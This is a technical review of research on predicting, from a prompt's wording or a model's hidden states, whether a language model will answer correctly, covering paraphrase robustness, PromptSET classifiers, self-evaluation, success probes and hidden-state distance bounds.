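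Ordinary rewording would probably cause fewer failures, because *Hallucination-R1* trained its paraphrase generator to produce versions that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, gets wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 55.1% of single paraphrases from the trained generator, compared with 34.0% from the generator without this training.

GPT-5's failures were also concentrated in a minority of questions, some of which failed under several phrasings. If each paraphrase had an independent 9.9% chance of failing, about 41% of the questions would have had at least one failure among their five paraphrases, but only 26% did.

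*Hallucination-R1* also compared the paraphrases that made Qwen2.5-3B fail with those that didn't. The two groups overlapped heavily in word count and in how deeply their grammar was nested, so longer or more complicated questions don't explain the failures. Here too, simple properties of the text are little help in predicting failure.

Many studies of paraphrasing summarise their results in ways that don't show how bad the worst prompt is. *RoParQ* (2025) tests newer models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, on three versions of each question. It measures robustness as the standard deviation of accuracy across the three versions. If a model gets 80% right on each version but fails on different questions each time, the standard deviation is zero, even though up to 60% of the questions have a version that the model gets wrong.

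Better data for repeating the probe experiment may already exist. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a model to paraphrase nearly 54,000 benchmark questions five times each, excluding only 31 that the model refused to reword. That is about 500 times the number of queries in RobustAlpacaEval. The questions have answer keys, so a repeat wouldn't need a model as judge. The answer choices also stay in the same order, so only the phrasing of the question changes.

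## Self-evaluation and trained classifiers: PromptSET and later evaluators

RobustAlpacaEval has only 100 queries, very few for training a classifier. PromptSET has 11,469 questions in ten phrasings each, and every question has an answer key, so scoring doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Razavi and colleagues used it to test three approaches to predicting, from a prompt's wording, whether a model would answer correctly: asking the models themselves, training text classifiers, and using methods from search engines.

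### Building PromptSET

The questions come from TriviaQA and from HotpotQA, which often requires combining facts from several documents. Razavi and colleagues dropped questions with fewer than 4 words or more than 40. They then asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo to write nine variations of each question that kept the meaning and didn't give away the answer. Finally, they ran all 114,690 prompts and recorded whether each answer matched the key.

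One HotpotQA question asks which actor played Newman in *Seinfeld* and also stars in *The Exes*. Llama answered the original wording correctly with "Wayne Knight". For a variation that asked for the actor's name, it answered "Jerry Seinfeld co-star", which is true but doesn't name him.

Some variations change more than the wording. *VAP3*, a later paper that uses the same dataset, lists the question "Which Monkee was born in Maryland but grew up in Washington DC?" One of its variations is "Who is the Monkee with a connection to the nation's capital?", which doesn't mention Maryland or growing up. A model may fail on this version because information is missing. A classifier could therefore do well partly by detecting vague questions, which is useful but isn't the same as predicting how a model responds to a true paraphrase.

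Razavi and colleagues put 70% of the questions in the training set and 30% in the test set, keeping all ten phrasings of each question in the same set. A classifier therefore can't do well on the test by memorising which questions the model got right, but it can still learn which kinds of question the model tends to get right.

### Methods from search engines

Query performance prediction estimates how good a search engine's results will be without anyone judging them for relevance. Some methods use only features of the query, and *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) gives query length and inverse document frequency as examples. Inverse document frequency is high for words that occur in few documents, so "Khartoum" scores higher than "city" and suggests a more specific search.

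Other methods run the search first and examine the results. One measures how widely the engine's relevance scores vary among the top documents, on the theory that a few documents should stand out if the search has worked. *PIE* (2025), a paper on predicting the quality of long answers, notes that methods with access to the results do much better in practice than those that use only the query. Only the weaker, query-only methods can be used on prompts.

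Razavi and colleagues tested four measures of specificity that need only the prompt, not a document collection. Each one places the prompt's words in a network of words with similar meanings and measures how central they are. In theory, a specific prompt is less ambiguous and so easier to answer. Razavi and colleagues turned each score into a prediction of success or failure by using the average score as the cutoff.

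They also tested BERT-PE, a query performance predictor that learns from examples. BERT converts the prompt into a vector, and a small network converts that into a probability of success. Their plain text classifier was also a BERT model trained on the same labels.

### Almost always yes

The table shows, in percent, how well several methods predicted whether Llama would answer correctly. "Yes if right" is the share of correctly answered prompts for which the method predicted success, or recall. "Yes if wrong" is the same share for the prompts that Llama got wrong. A useful predictor needs a large gap between the two. Razavi and colleagues don't report "yes if wrong" or the bottom row, but both can be calculated from their accuracy, precision and recall.

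| Method | TriviaQA: accuracy | Yes if right | Yes if wrong | HotpotQA: accuracy | Yes if right | Yes if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's self-evaluation | 47 | 98 | 96 | 17 | 94 | 93 |
| Specificity (closeness centrality) | 51 | 45 | 45 | 55 | 52 | 45 |
| BERT text classifier | 66 | 62 | 30 | 53 | 2 | 0 |
| BERT-PE | 65 | 64 | 35 | 71 | 59 | 28 |
| Always predicting failure | 55 | 0 | 0 | 89 | 0 | 0 |

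Llama predicted that it would succeed on nearly every prompt, whether or not it did. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.62 on TriviaQA. This was close to BERT-PE's 0.63, but predicting success for every prompt would also have scored 0.62. Mistral predicted success less often, but its predictions were hardly more informative. It predicted success for 77% of the TriviaQA prompts it got right and 72% of those it got wrong.

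Despite these results, the models may have had some information about whether they would succeed. A model could put the probability of "yes" at 99% for an easy prompt and 90% for a hard one, and still answer "yes" to both. Ranking prompts by that probability would have been a fairer test. But when Cao and colleagues had models choose between two phrasings, so they couldn't say yes to everything, three of the four models did no better than chance.

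### Why accuracy misleads on HotpotQA

BERT-PE's 71% on HotpotQA is the highest accuracy on either dataset, but it is worse than making no real prediction at all. Let *A* be the accuracy of a predictor, *P* its precision (the share of its "yes" predictions that are right), *R* its recall, and *π* the share of prompts that the model answered correctly. The predictor's errors are the successes it missed plus the failures it took for successes:

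1 − A = π(1 − R) + πR(1 − P)/P

BERT-PE had an accuracy of 0.710, a precision of 0.217 and a recall of 0.594. Putting these into the equation gives 0.290 = π × 2.55, so *π*, the share of HotpotQA prompts that Llama answered correctly, is about 11%. Predicting failure every time would therefore have been right about 89% of the time. The figures for Llama's self-evaluation and the specificity measures give the same 11%.

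BERT-PE still did better than chance, predicting success for 59% of the prompts Llama got right and 28% of those Llama got wrong. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures it correctly predicted, was 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing or always making the same prediction. On TriviaQA, its balanced accuracy was 65%. BERT-PE was therefore about equally skilled on the two datasets, although its accuracy was 10 points above that of always predicting failure on one and 18 points below on the other.

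The text classifier's HotpotQA figures are inconsistent with this, because they imply that Llama answered about 48% of the prompts correctly. They probably come from a different set of prompts, in which case the classifier's 53% accuracy can't be compared with BERT-PE's 71%. The classifier had learned little in any case, since it predicted success for almost none of the prompts.

### Hard questions and bad wordings

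PromptSET's labels reflect both how hard a question is and how well it is worded, and difficulty accounts for much of the pattern. Razavi and colleagues counted how many of a question's ten phrasings the model answered correctly. If the model got the original right, it usually got many of the variations right, but if it got the original wrong, the most common result was one correct phrasing out of ten. A classifier that judged only the question's difficulty, and so made the same prediction for all ten phrasings, would be right most of the time.

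Razavi and colleagues suggest that the specificity measures failed because the phrasings of a question are too similar in specificity. This could explain why the measures can't rank phrasings of one question, but not why they were also poor at telling questions apart, which is what scores on the benchmark mostly depend on.

Research on search engines has separated the two tasks more carefully. *Breaking Flat* (Santra, Basuchowdhuri and Ganguly, 2026) tested thirteen predictors on 97 queries and eight ranking models, the programs that order search results. Predicting which ranking model would do best on a given query was considerably harder than predicting which queries a given model would handle well. Different models return many of the same documents for one query, so a predictor has fewer differences to use than when it compares queries, which return different documents.

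The best methods also differed between the tests. Those that used relevance scores were good at comparing queries, while those that analyzed the text were better at comparing ranking models. Santra and colleagues varied the ranking model, not the wording, so the result applies to prompts only by analogy, but it suggests that the best predictor of hard questions may not be the best predictor of bad phrasings.

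PromptSET does contain differences between phrasings that a predictor could learn. Many questions were answered correctly in some phrasings and incorrectly in others. Llama and Mistral both failed some questions in the original wording, but one or both could answer a variation. The models also tended to do better on variations closer in meaning to the original. Razavi and colleagues suggest this may be because the models had seen the original questions in training. Another possible reason is that the closer variations lost less information.

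### Adding variations and adversarial training

*VAP3* tries to improve on BERT-PE by showing the classifier other phrasings of the question. It joins a prompt to one of its variations, passes the pair through BERT, and predicts the probability that the LLM will answer the original prompt correctly. It repeats this for every variation and averages the predictions.

The averaging makes sense for estimating a question's difficulty, since ten wordings give more information about what the question asks than one does. It is less suited to finding the worst wording, because any two wordings of a question are averaged with nearly all the same other wordings.

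*VAP3* also uses adversarial training, which means training a classifier on inputs altered to make it fail. *VAP3* slightly moves the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error:

altered prompt = prompt + ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

The gradient shows how changing each number in the vectors would affect the loss, and ε sets the size of the step. The altered copy keeps the original label, and the classifier trains on both versions. This is meant to make it ignore trivial changes such as typos.

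PromptSET exists because small changes in wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Training a classifier to ignore small changes might teach it to ignore some that matter, which would make bad phrasings harder to find. The steps change each number by at most 0.005, so their effect may be much weaker than that of replacing a word. The paper doesn't report results without this training, so the training's effect is unknown.

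*VAP3* is 69.3% accurate on TriviaQA and 73.0% on HotpotQA, compared with 64.8% and 71.0% for BERT-PE, but the equation above shows that the two sets of figures can't come from the same mix of prompts. *VAP3*'s results imply that Llama answered 67% of the TriviaQA prompts and 23% of the HotpotQA prompts correctly, while BERT-PE's imply about 46% and 11%. On *VAP3*'s mix, always predicting the more common outcome for each dataset would be about 67% accurate on TriviaQA and 77% on HotpotQA. *VAP3* beats that baseline by about two points on TriviaQA and falls four points short of it on HotpotQA.

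Averaging the share of successes and the share of failures correctly identified gives a fairer comparison, because the
result doesn't depend directly on how common success is. By this measure, *VAP3* scores about 63% on TriviaQA and 68% on HotpotQA, while BERT-PE scores 65% and 66%, so neither is clearly better. As in the original benchmark, the test questions are separate from the training questions, but *VAP3* reports no score for ranking different phrasings of the same question.

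The paper also tests several untrained measures of how much a question's phrasings differ. One calculates the volume the phrasings occupy in a space of meanings, on the theory that a tight cluster indicates a clear question. It reached 56% on TriviaQA and 53% on HotpotQA. Even if it had worked, a single volume for the whole cluster couldn't show which phrasing to avoid.

### Choosing an instruction for each question

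An older method, Prompt-OIRL, comes closer to testing different prompts on the same question. In *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL*, Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) kept each question fixed and varied the instruction given with it. They used arithmetic problems and six known instructions, including "The answer is:", "Let's think step by step:" and a longer one asking for a discussion among three experts.

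They ran each instruction on each problem and recorded whether the answer was right. They then converted the problems and instructions into vectors and used these records to train XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict success. For a new problem, the predictor scores every available instruction, and the language model runs only the highest-scoring one. With 110 instructions, this cost about $0.0006 per problem on GPT-3.5, compared with $0.10 for having the model try them all and check its own answers.

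Sun and colleagues tested the predictor on problems it hadn't seen, using GPT-3.5. Its accuracy was as high as 96% on one set of problems, but a predictor can score well on this measure by recognising easy problems. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, its accuracy was 65.6% and its precision 65.7%. A predictor that predicted success almost every time would also get nearly equal accuracy and precision.

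The results for choosing instructions are more informative. Across three models and three sets of problems, choosing an instruction for each problem did 8.8% better than always using the one that worked best in training. A predictor that recognised only hard problems couldn't produce this gain, because it would give every instruction the same score. Some of the instructions were new and might have been better for every problem, but adding them contributed only 1.8%, so most of the gain seems to have come from matching instructions to problems.

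This is evidence that a trained predictor can rank prompts for a single question, at least when the prompts are very different. Asking a model to work step by step instead of answering immediately changes what it does, whereas two paraphrases ask for the same thing. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and TigerBot 13B. Whether a prompt asks for step-by-step work probably matters less for current reasoning models, which work through problems without being told to.

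### An evaluator that reads both texts

In *Knowing How to Edit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the decision trees with a language model. They collected 11,530 question-instruction pairs from tests of logic, science and law. Some instructions were standard, others came from a language model, and the rest combined halves of two existing instructions. The researchers ran each pair ten times on Llama 3 8B and labeled it good if more than half of the answers were right. This label is less affected by chance than PromptSET's, which relies on a single answer.

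The evaluator is a copy of the same Llama model with a small number of trainable weights added. It reads the question and the instruction and estimates four quantities:

- how improbable the correct answer is for the model
- how similar the model's answers are when it runs the prompt repeatedly
- how much the instruction reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer
- how uncertain the model is when it sees the question without any instruction

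Measuring these directly would require running the prompt, and measuring the first would also require the correct answer. The evaluator learns to estimate them from the text, then combines the estimates with its own representation of the text to predict whether the prompt is good. Once trained, it can make this prediction before the prompt is run.

The new evaluator was correct on 83.7% of the validation prompts. Prompt-OIRL's approach reached 69% on the same data, even though Chen and colleagues gave it the measured values of the four quantities. The new evaluator's accuracy fell to 75.5% without the estimated quantities and to 67.3% without its representation of the text.

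Chen and colleagues trained the evaluator on 80% of the combinations of question and instruction and validated it on the other 20%, but they don't say whether they kept each question on one side of the split. The combinations come from seven sets of probably 100 to 200 questions each, which gives roughly 8 to 16 instructions per question. A random split would therefore put almost every validation question in the training data too, paired with other instructions. The evaluator could then learn which questions were hard and predict failure on them whatever the instruction. Chen and colleagues also don't report what share of the prompts were good, so it is unclear how far 83.7% is above what the evaluator would score by always giving the same answer.

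Of the four quantities, the model's uncertainty about the bare question had the most influence, with 33% of the total weight. It measures the question's difficulty and has the same value for every instruction, so it can't help rank the instructions. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the difficulty of the question and the ability of the model largely limit what a prompt can do. In an earlier comparison of eight possible measures, the three least useful were a language model's ratings of a prompt's clarity, coherence and specificity, which advice on writing prompts often recommends.

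No score measures how well the evaluator ranks different instructions for the same question. Chen and colleagues used the evaluator to decide which prompts to rewrite and what to change. With Llama 3, this raised accuracy from 55% to 70% on a legal task and from 47% to 52% on medical questions, a subject that wasn't in the training data. But the rewriting could have improved accuracy even if the evaluator hadn't picked the right prompts. Rewriting a random selection of prompts in the same way would have helped to show whether the evaluator's selection mattered.

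### Models that predict their own success

Training can also make self-evaluation much more accurate. *IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) adds a special token to the end of a prompt and trains Qwen3-8B to predict from it whether its own answer will be right. The trainable weights act only on this token, and the model doesn't use the token when it writes its answer, so the answers don't change. The model makes the prediction in the same forward pass that processes the prompt.

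This predicted success with an AUROC of 0.891 on a mixture of general-knowledge and maths questions. DeBERTa, a separate text classifier similar to BERT, reached 0.758. On HotpotQA, the figures were 0.863 and 0.718. Qwen answered 86% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, far more than the 11% in PromptSET, because these prompts included the documents needed to answer them.

Most of the advantage over DeBERTa came from access to the model's hidden states. Even without a special token, a simple classifier that read the hidden state of the last ordinary token reached 0.871 on the general questions and 0.810 on HotpotQA.

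Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to predict the success of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. It reached an AUROC of 0.838, almost the same as the 0.842 that the smaller model achieved when predicting its own success. The predictions therefore seem to depend mostly on difficulties that the two models share, and very little on information specific to the smaller model. Using such predictions to decide which questions to send to a larger model cut the larger model's use by up to half at the same reliability. But Cao and colleagues found that different models seldom do worst on the same phrasing of a prompt, so predictions based on shared difficulties may not help to find a particular model's worst phrasing.

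In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to predict whether a judge, Llama 3.3 70B, would grade their answers "great", "ok" or "bad". The questions covered medicine, facts, competition maths, scientific programming and university exams. Without help, the larger models and especially the reasoning models often predicted their grades fairly well, while the smaller ones typically did no better than random guessing.

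Ashley and colleagues tried two remedies. They either gave the model a report card listing its most common grade on each set of questions or trained it on the grades that the judge had actually given. For Llama 3.2 1B, the report card raised the accuracy of its predictions by an average of 55 percentage points, and training raised it by 52. Some other models benefited much less. Llama 3.1 8B gained nothing on average from the report card and 7 points from training, and the smallest model, MobileLLM, did slightly worse with either.

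The largest gain from a report card was 91 points, for Llama 3.2 1B on problems from AIME, a maths competition. The model needed only to recognise a competition problem and repeat the grade on the card. The test included only about eight of these problems, and the accuracy without a report card was measured on a different set of questions.

Both *IntroLM* and *RPRA* aim to identify the questions a model will fail, not the best instruction for a task or the worst wording of a question. Neither tests paraphrases. *IntroLM* might still score two wordings differently, since it reads the whole prompt. A report card is less likely to, because its grade for AIME problems stays the same when a problem is reworded.

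## Probes that predict success from the question alone

A model's hidden states can help predict whether it will answer correctly, even if it hasn't been trained to judge itself. *IntroLM* got most of its accuracy this way, and *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) had already found that probes on hidden states beat a BERT text classifier on all six datasets. Lugoloobi and colleagues studied such probes in more detail on maths and programming problems.

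### Where the probe reads and what it predicts

Software for chat models adds the same few tokens after every question to mark the end of the message and the start of the reply. But the model processes these tokens after the whole question, so their hidden states can carry information about it.

To choose the layer and token position, Lugoloobi and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training problems, kept the probe that did best on those, and ran it once on the test problems. The probes had three targets:

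- **Human difficulty**, a score from 0 to 1 calculated from the results of school students who took the AMC, a maths competition.
- **The model's success rate**, the share of its attempts at a problem that were correct.
- **Success or failure**, for example whether the most common of five answers was right.

For the first two targets, training chooses the weights *w* that minimise

average of (w·h − y)² + α‖w‖²

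Here *h* is the hidden state, *y* is the true value, and α sets the penalty for large weights. The penalty discourages memorisation, which is a risk because the probe has thousands of weights and only 640 AMC problems to train on. For the third target, the probe is a logistic regression with the same kind of penalty.

On the AMC problems, the predictions of human difficulty had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the true values, while the predictions of the models' own success rates had a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. The hidden states therefore gave a better indication of how hard students would find a problem than of whether the model would solve it.

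Difficulty for students also differed from difficulty for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The probe was better than the students' results at predicting which problems the model would fail. The model wrote more on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

### Accuracy by task

GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how much it reasons. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the most common of the model's five answers was right. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network. "Words only" is a classifier that uses the words of the problem and gives more weight to rare ones (TF-IDF).

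| Problems | Test problems | Linear, low reasoning | Linear, medium | Linear, high | Nonlinear, high | Words only, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.823 | 0.783 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 | n/a | 0.625 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.610 | 0.627 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition) | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.858 | 0.339 |

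The table omits the nonlinear result for AMC because its published figures are identical to the linear ones at all three settings, probably through a copying error.

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the linear probe's AUROC, averaged with equal weight across MATH, GSM8K and AIME, falls from 0.78 at low reasoning to 0.64 at high reasoning, while the nonlinear probe reaches 0.76 at high reasoning. They suggest that the information remains in the hidden states with longer reasoning, but in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

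However, the gap between 0.64 and 0.76 comes entirely from AIME. At high reasoning, the model solved 28 of the 30 problems, so the AUROC depends on how the probe ranked two failures against 28 successes. The linear probe ranked 21 of those 56 pairs correctly, and the nonlinear probe 48. On MATH and GSM8K, which have thousands of test problems, the linear probe did better.

The AMC results are stronger evidence that prediction gets harder with more reasoning, because the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.691 on nearly 3,000 problems. The words-only classifier also got worse, from 0.692 to 0.625. Its input is the same at every reasoning setting, so a change in the hidden states can't explain its decline. The problems that the model still fails after long reasoning are probably harder to identify from the question. The outcome may depend more on mistakes the model makes while reasoning,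 after the probe has made its prediction. On MATH, however, the probe did just as well at high reasoning.

The probes are accurate enough to help choose a model for each problem. On MATH, a router using them solved 92.1% of problems for $12.56, while GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning solved 92.0% for $40. But the same model at medium reasoning solved 91.4% for $11.78, so most of the saving was available without a probe.

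### Programming and prompt length

A probe could predict failure just by detecting long questions, which tend to be harder. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested for this with 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-4B wrote one program for each task, and 40% of the programs passed the tests. A linear probe on the hidden state of the last prompt token predicted which ones would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits into training and test tasks, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

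Di Cicco then removed the effect of length from the hidden states. For each of the 2,560 numbers in a state, he fitted a straight line to its relation with prompt length and kept only what the line didn't explain:

adjusted hₖ = hₖ − (aₖ + cₖ · length)

A probe trained on the adjusted states still reached 0.842, so the original result was not mainly due to length.

Length is a weak baseline, though. Lugoloobi and colleagues' words-only classifier scored 0.86 and 0.84 for two Qwen coding models on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.91 and 0.90 for the linear probes. For a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it did slightly better than the probe. Di Cicco's tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers, but he didn't test how well the tier or the wording alone predicted success. He also stopped each program at 1,024 tokens. Any task that needed a longer program was bound to fail, so the probe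 could have done well partly by estimating the solution's length.

Predictions of code correctness were weaker in a larger study. In *PreMaQ*, Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) used 2,695 Python tasks and four models with up to 27 billion parameters. They trained neural networks on internal activations from all layers at the last prompt token. The predictions had an average Spearman correlation of 0.32 with the share of tests each program passed, and the median across the 16 combinations of model and benchmark was 0.24.

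These figures are on a different scale from Di Cicco's. If a share *p* of tasks succeed, an AUROC converts to a Spearman correlation as follows:

correlation = (2 · AUROC − 1) · √(3p(1 − p))

Di Cicco's 0.881 converts to a correlation of about 0.65, twice the PreMaQ average. Part of the difference may come from easy benchmarks, where many programs pass every test and the resulting ties limit how high the correlation can be. On one of these benchmarks, the largest model passed 97% of tests on average.

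PreMaQ was better at predicting two measures of how easy the code would be to maintain, with average correlations of 0.57 and 0.65. The second measure depends heavily on the program's length and complexity, which the task largely determines. A hidden state that reflects the task's requirements could therefore predict maintainability without containing much information about whether the program will work.

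### What hidden states add to simpler information

To measure how much a probe adds to information that is easier to get, researchers build the best predictor they can without hidden states, then check whether adding the states improves it or whether a probe outperforms it. The probe's AUROC alone doesn't show this.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the probe on Qwen3-1.7B was only 2.4 points better than the strongest of four baselines built from the question. On questions about events before the model's training cutoff, it was 3.0 points better, but on the obscure ones it was 2.5 points worse. Even a useless probe would tend to score slightly higher than the baseline, because its score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of only four.

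The probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the strongest baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, while Qwen's margins were only 4.4 and 9.6. Llama often refuses to answer, but its probe wasn't only predicting refusals, since the margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points when refusals were left out. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 5.8 on PopQA. One possible explanation is that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly. Qwen's published reports describe no such training.

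Hidden states can add a lot of information, at least in some models, but here that information is probably about whether a fact is stored in the model. If the model hasn't stored who won an award in 1968, rewording the question will seldom help, and a probe that detects the missing fact would give every phrasing a similarly low score.

The model's output contains much of the same information. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the prompt, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers into one baseline. Adding the hidden states from the point where the model gives its answer raised the AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for Llama 3.1 8B on a task that required recalling catalogue numbers of security weaknesses and attack techniques. There was almost no room to improve, since the catalogue number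 in the answer alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983.

The gains were larger on multiple-choice questions, at 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, though Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline included the full text of the response. These results show that a probe can be accurate by itself and still add very little to a baseline. Both the baseline and the hidden states come from after the model has responded, so the results don't measure how much a forecast made before the answer could add.

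Kirin compared a probe with text classifiers given the same text. It tested them on logic puzzles, using a looped model, which runs its layers several times for each token. After 48 tokens of reasoning, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.683 on 1,164 questions. DeBERTa, trained on the prompt and the same 48 tokens, reached 0.701. A baseline of token probabilities and simple facts about the question, such as the number of steps in the proof, reached 0.681. Adding the model's hidden states to this baseline raised its AUROC to 0.734, but the confidence interval for the gain just included zero.

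Kirin also tested the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. Adding it to the facts about the question raised the AUROC by 0.026, and the interval again included zero. On these puzzles, then, a forecast from the question alone added little to an estimate of difficulty.

When Kirin compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, a classifier that used only the visible words ranked 75% of the pairs correctly, and the probe ranked 74% correctly. A probe that reads only the prompt couldn't be tested on these pairs, because the hidden state before the answer is identical for both.

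### Why this doesn't conflict with the paraphrase results

Cao and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of phrasings of the same query, and it did no better than chance. This is compatible with an AUROC of 0.85 on MATH because the two tests require different information. A probe's score is *w·h + b*, so the difference between its scores for two phrasings with hidden states *h₁* and *h₂* is

(w·h₁ + b) − (w·h₂ + b) = w·(h₁ − h₂)

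Anything the two states have in common cancels out. Two phrasings of a geometry problem share the topic, the facts needed and most of the difficulty, which are the properties that best separate problems a model can solve from those it can't.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained their probes on one wording per problem, so the training data didn't show how rewording a problem changes the model's success. The probes might still predict these changes by accident, for example if an ambiguous wording looks like a hard problem, but nobody has checked.

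The same difficulty arises in research on other kinds of behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses hidden states to predict how different system prompts will affect a model's behaviour. Because the states also reflect the question being asked, it averages each system prompt's score over many questions. This works for a system prompt that will be reused, but not for someone who has only one question.

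In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe separated prompts written as tests from prompts typical of real use with an AUROC above 0.70. But its scores for individual prompts correlated at less than 0.19 with a judge's ratings of the model's responses. A probe can therefore tell two groups of prompts apart and still be nearly useless for ranking prompts within a group.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a small experiment in which Llama 3.2 3B counted ten repeated tokens under different wordings of the same instruction. The model output 14 with the original wording and 10 with a "how many" wording. In both cases, the hidden state entering a late layer already pointed to 10. A probe using only this value would have predicted success for both wordings. The full hidden state may have differed in a way a better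 probe could use.

### The missing test

To find out whether success probes can identify bad wordings, researchers would need to hold the question fixed and compare only phrasings with different outcomes. The test could work as follows:

1. Collect questions with known answers, and write several phrasings of each that people agree mean the same thing.
2. Run every phrasing many times to estimate its success rate.
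3. Save the hidden state for each phrasing before the model starts its answer.
4. Train the probe on some of the questions and test it on others, keeping all phrasings of a question together.
5. For each test question, pair the phrasings that succeed more often with those that succeed less often, and count how often the probe scores the better one higher.

Prompt length, perplexity and a text classifier should be tested on the same pairs, because phrasings of one question can differ in length and vocabulary.

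The repeated runs matter because a single answer is a noisy label. Suppose one phrasing succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%. If each is run once and the outcomes differ, the better phrasing is the one that succeeded in only 69% of cases:

0.6 × 0.6 / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.69

Even a perfect predictor would then appear to be wrong almost a third of the time.

The test also needs many questions, because pairs from the same question aren't independent. A question with five good and five bad phrasings produces 25 pairs, while one with nine good and one bad produces only nine. Weighting questions equally would keep a few of them from dominating the result. With one pair from each of 1,000 questions, random guessing would usually score between about 47% and 53%, so the test could distinguish 55% accuracy from guessing.

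Cao and colleagues ran a small version of this test, but no one appears to have run it on a large set of questions with answer keys, such as PromptSET.

The closest recent work is *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026), which uses physics problems written in four versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a moving object and also mentions the area of the laboratory floor. Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer, 36 joules, in all four versions. But when the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres, the probability it assigned to that answer fell by nearly two-thirds.

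Mishra and colleagues called a problem sensitive if any of the changes lowered the probability of the right answer by about 39% or more. Half of the 140 problems they labelled for Qwen were sensitive. A probe on the hidden states, averaged over the four versions, predicted the sensitive ones with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier that used the model's uncertainty about its next token did almost as well, at 0.727, and one that used the words of the prompt reached 0.651.

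This predicts which problems are fragile, not which version of a problem will do worst. Averaging the four hidden states removes the differences that could distinguish the versions, and a drop in confidence doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer. The versions also aren't paraphrases, because each contains a different number. But Mishra and colleagues did measure the probability of the right answer for every version, so they could test whether a probe that reads each version separately can identify the one where that probability is lowest.

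## Comparing the hidden states of a question and its rewrite

Comparing two phrasings of a question may be easier than using a probe to detect bad wording from one phrasing alone. We can run the question and its rewrite through the model and measure the distance between their hidden states at some layer. A large distance means the model has processed the two texts differently, and its answers may differ too. The comparison takes one more forward pass than probing a single phrasing.

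### How far the answer can move

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use calculus to connect this distance to the answer. Let *h₀* be the hidden state for a prompt, *h₁* the hidden state for its rewrite, and *p* the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The gradient *g* has one entry for each number in *h₀*, which measures how fast log *p* would rise if that number increased. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the model as a straight line near *h₀*:

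log p(h₁) − log p(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The right-hand side is a dot product. It equals the length of *g*, times the distance between the two states, times the cosine of the angle between *g* and the shift from *h₀* to *h₁*. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so the size of the change has an approximate upper limit:

|log p(h₁) − log p(h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the gradient has length 0.5 and the states are 4 apart, the log probability can change by at most 2, so the probability can rise or fall by a factor of up to 7.4.

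The limit is approximate because a straight line describes the model well only when the two states are close. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to keep the limit from rising. Liu and Chu conclude that paraphrases move apart in language models, whereas pictures of the same class moved closer together in an image classifier they tested. The contrast may be weaker than it looks, because they scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. Part of the growth in Llama's distances may also come from hidden states getting longer with depth.

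Liu and Chu compared the limit with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how much a model's correctness depends on the prompt. The score for one question is the share of prompt pairs in which one prompt leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. If a model answers correctly with 11 of 12 prompts, 11 of the 66 pairs differ in this way, so the score is 0.17. The model's overall score is the average over questions.

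Within each series of models, those with a higher average limit tended to have a higher PromptSensiScore. Liu and Chu call the correlation strong, but they show only fitted lines and give no coefficient, and each series has only two or three models. All eleven models are small (the largest is Qwen1.5-4B), and some are GPT-2 models from 2019. The twelve prompts are templates placed around the same question, such as "Please answer the following question". The correlation is therefore about which models are sensitive to templates, and can't be used to predict which wording of a question will fail.

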